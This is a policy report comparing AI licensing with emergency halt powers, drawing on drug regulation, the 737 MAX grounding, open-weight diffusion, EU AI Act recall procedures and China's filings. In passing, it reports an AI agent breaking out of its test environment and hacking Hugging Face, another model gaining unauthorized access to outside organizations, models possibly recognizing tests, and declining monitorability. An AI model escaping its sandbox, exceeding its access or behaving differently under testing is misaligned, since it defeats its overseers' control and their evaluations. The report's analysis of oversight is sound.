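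A licensing agency could quickly approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's. It could also hint that an application would go more smoothly if the model answered political questions differently. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* asks conservatives and liberals to imagine their political opponents "dictating what AI can and cannot say".

This has happened in broadcasting. American television stations need a federal license and have to renew it. In September 1972 President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating Watergate, would have "damnable" problems renewing its station licenses. Within months, some of his associates challenged the licenses of the company's Florida stations. The challenges failed, but the Post's publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that the legal costs came to well over $1 million.

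The law offers some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials can't use their regulatory power to coerce companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. But a hint over the phone leaves little evidence, and a company waiting for approval has good reason not to sue.

Supporters of licensing reply that officials already have this kind of discretion, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, complained that nobody had written rules for switching a model off. He wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks on it. Congress could require all four for a license or for an emergency order.

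Even with good rules, a license requirement would give officials leverage over every release, whereas an emergency power is supposed to apply only in an emergency. But the emergency power's advantage is limited, because the threat of an order alone can give officials the same leverage, as the GPT-5.6 launch showed.

### What drug approval delays have cost

Economists have studied the harm from waiting for permission most closely in medicine. Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object to its safety within a set period. The 1962 drug amendments required companies to get the FDA's approval first and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

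The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic study of the amendments in 1973. About 42 new drugs a year reached the market from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using data from before the amendments, he estimated that without them companies would have kept introducing drugs at close to the old average rate. He therefore attributed almost the entire drop to the law. He also thought that the market had already penalized companies for selling ineffective drugs, and that patients therefore gained little in return. He estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

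Later work weakened both conclusions. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. During that decade, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American law can't explain the British decline, so it probably explains only part of the American one. The FDA also reviewed more than 3,400 products that it had cleared before the amendments, and by 1984 it had found over 1,000 of them ineffective, so many ineffective drugs had evidently survived in the market.

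Evidence on faster drug reviews is also mixed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

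Delay clearly does harm, though Peltzman's figure probably overstates it. Delaying AI models would also postpone their benefits. Krikorian says the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview exposed them. A 30-day review would postpone such work only briefly, but a year-long review could last longer than a model stays at the frontier.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug's side effects fall mainly on patients who might also benefit from it. An AI-assisted attack could kill people who never used the model, so users' willingness to take a risk is a weaker reason to allow its release.

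Delay is mainly an objection to licensing, because an emergency order doesn't make harmless models wait.

### Fixed costs and established companies

Suppose an application costs $20 million in testing, legal work and staff time. That is 1 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that spends $100 million.

Thomas found a similar pattern in a 1990 study of the drug industry, concluding that FDA regulation had sharply reduced the research productivity of small companies, while the largest ones gained sales because they faced less competition. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that established industries often seek regulation themselves, partly to keep out rivals, which is what critics mean by regulatory capture. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* similarly argues that AI policy too often blurs national security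 with "incumbent protection".

Supporters of licensing usually reply that it would cover only frontier models, and that a company that can afford to train one can afford to apply. Limiting licensing this way would protect start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but it would do less for a new company training its first frontier model, or for a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them.

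Compliance costs can also favor large companies without licensing. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology vendors and the market became more concentrated in Google's favor. An emergency power would impose the lowest fixed costs, unless Congress also required developers to prepare for shutdowns.

### Whether anyone can certify a model

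Opponents of AI licensing doubt that anyone can test a frontier model well enough to certify it. An aircraft type certificate is useful because engineers know how to test a wing. Without comparable tests for AI, a regulator might reject every model or issue licenses that give the public false confidence.

Recent reviews give this objection a lot of support. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling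 out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A regulator could have licensed those models because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but that reason weakens with each more capable model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models might recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make their good behavior in them less informative.

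Monitoring a model after its release is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that monitors read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. Weaker monitoring would undermine license conditions that rely on it. It would also undermine emergency orders, because officials can't halt a danger that nobody notices.

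Supporters of licensing answer that poor tests are a reason to withhold permission, because the developer bears the burden of proof. This could amount to a moratorium on the most capable models, and its supporters would have to show that the danger justifies giving up those models' benefits.

A regulator could also certify less by granting a narrower license, such as one that limits access to vetted customers and expires after a few months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing one model at its public release. This counts more against a license based on a single test before launch than against one that a developer has to keep renewing.

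Licensing might also improve the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although it removed nothing. A license applicant would have no veto over the regulator's findings. But better access wouldn't resolve every question. METR's researchers had extensive access to private data and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

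### Foreign competition

Opponents also fear that customers will switch to Chinese models if American ones have to wait for permission. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a new open-weight model the day after the June letter and advertised it as available across borders. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic rose from less than 2 percent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The letter can't explain much of that growth, because their article appeared less than three weeks after it, and the models' low prices are a likelier cause.

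Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose export controls on models but favor regulation at home. They point out that China already requires a security assessment and a filing before a public launch, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This is good evidence against the claim that the country would lose the industry to China if it required any review. The example won't reassure people who worry that reviewers would make demands about content, since Chinese regulators also control models' political output.

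The competition objection applies to any halt, with or without a license. It is strongest when comparable models are available elsewhere. According to Krikorian, more than 80 security leaders made this point against the June shutdown.

### Liability and transparency instead

Many opponents of licensing would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) recommended using existing law on defamation, fraud, consumer protection and discrimination instead of creating special regimes for AI. The Third Circuit's ruling leaves room for this, because the court said the First Amendment does not give manufacturers absolute protection when defective code causes damage. Florida has sued OpenAI over what it calls a defective product. A European Union directive goes further by treating AI systems as products and holding developers liable for defects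 even without proof of carelessness. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

Liability lets the company that knows the product best choose the precautions, and nobody has to wait for approval. But Steven Shavell, an economist of law, explained in 1984 why it can fail. A company has too little incentive to be careful if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if its victims might never be able to sue it. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for only a tenth of it. Victims of a cyberattack may also be unable to show which model the attacker used. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) warns that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, which would make such cases even harder.

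A developer may be unable to pay for the damage a catastrophe causes. As a partial remedy, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and someone can trace it to the developer.

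Transparency laws make developers publish safety plans or test results so that customers, researchers and insurers can judge the risk themselves. Complying with them costs less than getting a license. But some of the most useful evidence is commercially sensitive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how AI affects Anthropic's research, saying the information could help other developers move faster. A regulator could see such evidence in confidence, whether or not it had the power to license.

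Liability and transparency rules don't let officials stop a model, so people who prefer them to licensing still have to decide what officials should be able to do in an emergency. They can consistently support a narrow halt power, as long as they accept that it raises the same questions as licensing about speech, official discretion and foreign competition.

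## Whether an order can reach every running copy

Officials with clear legal authority to stop a model still have to reach every computer that runs it. That can take an evening if the developer controls all the copies, as the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, no order can reach every copy. Many commercial models fall between these two cases because cloud companies and some customers also hold copies.

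### From the order to the stored weights

Suppose an official orders a developer to stop all use of a hosted model. The shutdown then has six steps:

1. The order reaches the developer. Nothing has changed on the servers yet, so customers can keep using the model until an employee acts.
2. The developer closes its access gateway, the servers that check customers' credentials and pass their requests to the model. Its own API and apps stop answering, but customers who buy the model from a cloud company may still get through.
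3. The cloud companies close their gateways. Anthropic, for example, also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Jobs that the servers accepted earlier, such as an overnight batch of documents, can still finish.
4. The developer and the cloud companies shut down the servers that run the model for customers, which ends the unfinished jobs. The developer's staff may still have the model on separate internal servers.
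5. The developer shuts down its internal copies, including any that AI agents are using for research. An engineer with access to the stored weights can still load them onto a new server.
6. The developer locks up the stored weights, for example by encrypting the files and splitting the key between two people. Nobody at the company can now restart the model alone, but copies held elsewhere can still run.

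The June letter didn't require Anthropic to end all internal use or lock up the weights.

Anyone with an account can check whether a developer has shut off public access to a model. Internal use is much harder to check from outside. Barnett and colleagues consider periodic data center inspections technically ready, but they give their lowest readiness rating to software that monitors what the chips are doing. An official who wants proof that a developer has stopped using its own model would therefore have to send inspectors.

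### The comparison with the 737 MAX

Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX took many more decisions. On March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, 59 operators had 387 of the airplanes worldwide, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). Only 74 were registered in the United States. The FAA could keep the others out of American territory, but it couldn't stop a Chinese airline from flying one between Chinese cities.

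China was the first to ground its MAX planes, all 96 of them, on March 11. Indonesia followed nine hours later, and the European Union's regulator suspended flights on March 12. That evening the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", according to its collected statements on the MAX (FAA, 2021). It reversed itself the next day. By March 18 the whole fleet was on the ground, and more than 70 aviation authorities had issued bans or suspensions.

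The return to service was just as divided, with the FAA telling foreign regulators that each country would have to decide for itself when the plane could fly again.

A model served through an API is easier to halt than an aircraft fleet because every request passes through systems that one company controls. The developer can shut off access without the cooperation of 59 airlines or 70 governments, and customers can't keep using the model once it does.

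Aircraft are easier to count than copies of a model. A regulator can list every Boeing 737 MAX by its registration number, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in minutes or hours, and no public register tracks the copies. A regulator trying to halt a model also depends heavily on the one company that runs its API, whereas most of the MAX fleet would have stayed on the ground in 2019 even if one airline had defied the order.

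### Copies that the developer doesn't control

A cloud partner may hold its own copy of the weights. Amazon runs other companies' models through its Bedrock service and, according to Amazon's documentation, copies each model into accounts that the model's developer can't enter. A developer ordered to halt a model can ask Amazon to switch off such a copy but can't do it directly. Officials can solve this by also addressing the order to the cloud companies, if they know which ones hold the weights.

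Private deployments are harder to reach. Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs in customers' own data centers, including some with no connection to the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A developer can't send a shutdown command to a disconnected machine, so someone at the site has to turn the model off. The developer would need an up-to-date list of these sites, with a contact at each.

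Thieves and leakers can put copies beyond the reach of any order. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required a sophisticated attack on the developer's servers. Barnett and colleagues rate the security of model weights as needing significant work before it is ready for real-world use.

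Whether an order can reach a copy on a foreign server depends more on who controls the copy than on where the server is. An American developer can switch off a copy it runs in Frankfurt as easily as one in Ohio. But if a German company holds the weights and runs them itself, American officials may need the German government's help to stop it. The FAA was in a similar position in 2019, when it had authority over only part of the Boeing 737 MAX fleet.

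### Customers who depend on the model

Airlines flew the MAX about 8,600 times a week before the grounding. Afterward, they had to cancel flights or find other planes, but they knew how to do both. About 30 MAXs were in American airspace when the FAA issued its order, and all could land normally.

Anthropic said the model it had to withdraw in June was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its models also run inside other companies' systems. The Indian company TCS plans to give them to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and to build products on them for clients in finance, healthcare and government. If a model becomes unavailable while an agent is using it to move a bank's customer records to a new system, the bank might be left with two incomplete sets of records.

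An order could reduce this damage by giving customers a few hours to finish work in progress. That delay makes sense if the danger comes from new misuse, but not if it comes from the agents already running.

Customers may also react in ways that weaken the next order. After the June letter, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that foreign leaders worried American regulators could arbitrarily cut off their projects. A company or government with that worry has a good reason to switch to open weights that it can run itself, and a future order could not reach customers that had switched.

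Users can put pressure on a developer too. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the model for paying subscribers within days. A regulator that halted a popular model would probably face similar complaints.

### Slowing a model or removing one feature

A developer that hosts its model can limit how many requests each customer sends, remove a feature, return to an earlier version or close individual accounts without switching the model off.

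Rate limits work best against misuse that needs many requests. If an attacker needs 100,000 requests to search a company's software for flaws, a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account makes the search take 100 days. But an attacker with 100 fake accounts could finish in one day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the developer checks who its customers are. A rate limit also does little against someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

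Removing a feature leaves the rest of the model available. In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI restricted image editing in its Grok chatbot after people used it to undress photographs of women and children. It first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, then tried to block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In the following weeks, reporters could still sometimes get sexualized images from Grok. Blocking a type of request requires software that recognizes it, and users look for ways around that software. Switching off image editing altogether would have been more reliable, but it would also have blocked every harmless use.

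The same problem would have limited a partial halt of Fable 5. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, so telling the model to refuse more hacking requests might not have been enough. Anthropic could have removed the model's ability to run code on its servers, but users could still have asked the model for code and run it themselves.

Returning to an earlier version is a good option when a recent update caused the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. It first changed the model's standing instructions, which took effect quickly, and then spent about 24 hours replacing the model with the previous version. Going back doesn't help if the earlier version has the same dangerous ability.

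Monitoring lets a developer act against individual accounts. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Nobody can impose a similar condition on a person who runs downloaded weights at home.

### What the DeepSeek blocks left running

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights on January 20, 2025, and also offered it through a free app.

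On January 28, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

In February, South Korea's privacy regulator announced that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads of its app in the country. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available. The app returned to Korean app stores in April. Taiwan and Australia barred only government bodies from using DeepSeek.

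R1's weights stayed in use throughout. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their own clouds the same week Italy acted against the app. In February the American search company Perplexity published a modified version, trained to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. An Italian with a powerful enough computer could run either version without sending any data to DeepSeek.

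The regulators were worried about personal data going to China, so they had no reason to pursue those copies. The blocks show how little an order against a developer's app affects a model with open weights, though the regulators weren't trying to recall the model. If Italy had been worried about what R1 could do, it would have needed to find every person and company running a copy and order them to stop.

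Download figures give a rough idea of how many copies there could be. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed one billion downloads. Later that year, Alibaba reported more than 600 million downloads of its Qwen models and over 170,000 modified versions made by other people. These totals overstate the number of copies in use because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, but they also exclude copies that people share privately.

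### How far open weights trail the best closed models

The gap between open-weight and closed models determines how long a halt can keep an ability from becoming widely available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a public closed model scored at least as high on the same index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and several other leading releases were roughly two to six months behind.

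On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and matched a level closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give different answers:

- Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.
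- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in the skills that worried officials in June.
- The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones.

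The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that Raschka's figures may make open models look better than they are, since developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Raschka also points out that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

Even so, the lag is short compared with most regulatory proceedings. Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, so Kimi also outscores the older Fable 5. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, less than five months after the Commerce Department's letter. Kimi may still be worse than Fable 5 at hacking, because a model can score well overall and still be weak in one area. But if the department had kept Fable 5 offline until winter, people could have downloaded a model that was better overall.

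### What a license could do for open weights

A license can keep dangerous weights off the internet only if the regulator acts before their release. The regulator could refuse permission, or let the developer offer the model through an API for several months while testers look for dangers. It should also test versions with the safeguards removed, because users can remove them by fine-tuning. The obstacle to limiting open releases is political. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle.

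If the regulator suspends the license after release, the developer has to stop distributing the files and may have to hold back its next model, but existing copies keep running. Suspension is therefore a much weaker sanction for the developer than for an airline, which needs its certificate for every flight.

An American license also wouldn't bind most of the leading open-weight developers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026. Chinese companies made nine of them, and OpenAI made the other, gpt-oss.

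After an open-weight model is released, a regulator's best option is to target large hosts, the companies that run such models for paying customers. Most people need a host for the biggest models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up some 550 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, while a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A licensing law could require large hosts to stop serving a named model, whoever developed it, and that would cut off many businesses and casual users.

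An order to hosting companies wouldn't cut off a criminal group or a foreign government with its own servers. Hosts would also have trouble recognizing modified copies. They can identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Some capable models don't need a host at all. DeepSeek released smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the smallest can run on a laptop. Barnett and colleagues hope a halt could leave consumer computers alone, but they make an exception if sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

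## How the European Union can restrict or recall a model without a license

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, tell a developer to withdraw a frontier model that the Commission never had to approve. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. Officials have publicly raised the possibility of a recall, but there is no report that they had requested one by early December 2026.

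### Notification without approval

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

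Article 52 of the Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can know this before training ends because they reserve computing power well in advance, according to Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject that argument. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when the developer hasn't reported it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk.

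The notification that Article 52 requires is too weak to count as prior authorization. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, and if the Commission rejects its argument that the model poses no systemic risk, the developer takes on extra duties but can still release the model. By contrast, a company that wants to test a drug in people has to give the FDA 30 days to object. The registration of food facilities is a closer American comparison, but even that gives officials more control, because the FDA can suspend a facility's registration, while the Commission can't stop a model by taking it off a list.

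From the notification, the Commission learns which company is responsible for a model, often before the model is released. A developer that fails to notify the Commission has broken the Act, which could matter if the Commission later wants to issue an urgent order.

### From a question to a recall

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If the AI Office suspects that a developer is falling short, it would normally proceed in this order:

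1. It talks to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice".
2. The Commission sends a formal request for documents or information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must give its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incomplete or misleading answers.
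3. The AI Office evaluates the model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk.
4. The Commission requests measures under Article 93. It can ask the developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".
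5. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the evaluation procedure, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights and for any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. These powers would let officials get information comparable to what a license applicant would submit, though they would have to ask for it.

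Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the action be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Commission needs less evidence to recall a model than to ask for a new safeguard. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* nevertheless describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence.

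A court probably wouldn't read it that way. EU law requires officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works, and a recital reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes recalls as a way to enforce the developer's obligations. The Commission would therefore have a much stronger case if it had first evaluated the model and found a breach that a milder measure couldn't fix, though nobody can be sure until a developer challenges a request.

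Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Unlike Anthropic's promises to the US government in June, these commitments would be part of a formal decision, and the Commission could reopen its proceedings if the developer broke them.

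### Fines and court review

Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer can be fined for ignoring one. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion. If the model earns the developer several times that in Europe, a fine alone might not persuade the developer to comply. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which other EU laws use to charge a company for each day it fails to comply, but sets no amount for them.

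A fine also takes time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The Commission can fine the developer only for intentional or negligent conduct. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The courts can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A decision stays in force during a case unless a judge suspends it. Developers also have procedural rights taken from EU product-safety law. An authority normally has to give a company at least 10 working days to comment before it acts, but in an emergency it can act first and hear from the company afterward.

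### Urgent orders

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can keep a model off the market before it opens a case, on a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. This rule took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

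The Commission's interim order is in substance a standalone halt order, and it is the part of the European system most like the emergency powers that some members of Congress want. But it requires an apparent breach as well as a danger. A developer that had complied fully with the Act could argue that the Commission has no basis for issuing one, even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

A developer could also challenge the order's legal basis. The Commission wrote the regulation under two provisions of the Act that require it to set out arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fine proceedings. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention an interim order to keep a model off the market. When the rules were still a draft, the trade publication PPC Land described them as procedural and said they created no new substantive obligations. A developer could reasonably argue that a power to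 block its product goes beyond procedure. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order as punishable conduct, though the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying breach.

### What a recall would mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, and recalling it means getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled for those who already have it. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, which inserts the Act's definitions into the text, defines "making available" but not the withdrawal or recall of a model.

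The two measures have nearly the same effect on a model served through an API, because the developer closes European customers' access, which ends both new sales and existing use. The Act governs supply on the European market, so the developer could keep serving everyone else. Location and billing records would help it identify European customers, so a European recall needn't cause a worldwide outage as the June letter did. Some Europeans would get around the block by disguising their location.

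A model built into another company's product is harder to restrict or recall. If the product calls the model over the internet, part of the product stops working when the developer closes access. If the other company runs its own copy of the weights, the developer may be unable to switch it off, and Article 93 applies only to the model's provider. Officials might then have to act against the finished product under the rules for AI systems.

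Who would do that depends on the product. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A developer's own chatbot would therefore usually come under the AI Office. That supervision also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including certain uses by banks, police and courts. For those, and for most products that run on somebody else's model, the Commission would need help from national authorities.

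A recall could accomplish little once people have downloaded a model's weights. The developer could remove its files, ask other websites to do the same and warn users. The Act's definition of a recall, written for AI systems, covers "any measure aiming to" have the product returned or disabled, so a developer could arguably comply while thousands of copies kept running. The Commission would do better to block such a model before its release, and the interim order is its only tool plainly meant for that.

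### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says its powers include requesting information, getting access to models, requiring corrective measures, ordering recalls and imposing fines, although models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but left these powers in place. The Commission's text of Articles 91 to 93 and 101, which set out these powers, shows no amendments as of July 27.

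The first test came almost immediately, when over the summer an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

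On September 11, a Commission spokesman threatened recalls when asked about the agents, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The day before, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had earlier offered the agency access to its Mythos model, so the tests don't show that the Commission can force a reluctant developer to give it access to a model.

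In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

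The Commission is investigating two companies, but there has been no reported proceeding toward a fine, request under Article 93 or interim order. As far as is known, it has used only the first two of the five steps, dialogue and formal requests for information. It may have started slowly because it judged that neither incident justified a halt, so its pace so far is weak evidence of how fast it could move in an emergency. Staffing is a more specific worry. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers began.

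The Act shows that lawmakers can, at least on paper, combine a halt power with standing duties, access to the model and court review without requiring a license. A developer can offer commitments to avoid a recall, but Article 93 doesn't specify what the developer must prove to bring a recalled model back. Without anything like the FAA's certification rules, the Commission would have to decide that during the dispute.

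The investigation may first have to settle whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the two incidents. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could recall a model from its customers but couldn't stop the developer from testing an unreleased one that keeps breaking out. A license required only for release would leave the same gap.

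## Whether China's algorithm and generative AI filings work as revocable licenses

China's system is nearly the reverse of the European one. A company can't launch a public chatbot until officials accept its filing, but the written rules contain little about withdrawing that acceptance if the model later proves dangerous. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs two filing procedures. The older one, for algorithms, is mostly paperwork, while the newer one, for generative AI, is much more like a license.

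### The algorithm filing

In March 2022 China began regulating recommendation algorithms, such as the software that chooses the next video in an app. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) require filings from services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", but don't define either phrase. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, report that in practice the filing requirement covers all AI services open to the Chinese public, including foreign ones.

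A provider has to file online within ten working days of starting its service. The filing includes a description of the service, the type of algorithm, the provider's own assessment of the algorithm's security, and a summary for publication. Officials then have 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. They can refuse a filing only if the paperwork is incomplete. As written, this procedure is a registration rather than a permission, because the service can already be running when the provider files.

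By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations, according to Pi and colleagues. Some local governments pay companies to register. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per registered algorithm.

### The generative AI filing

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 algorithm rules. Read literally, these requirements would let a company launch a chatbot and file ten working days later.

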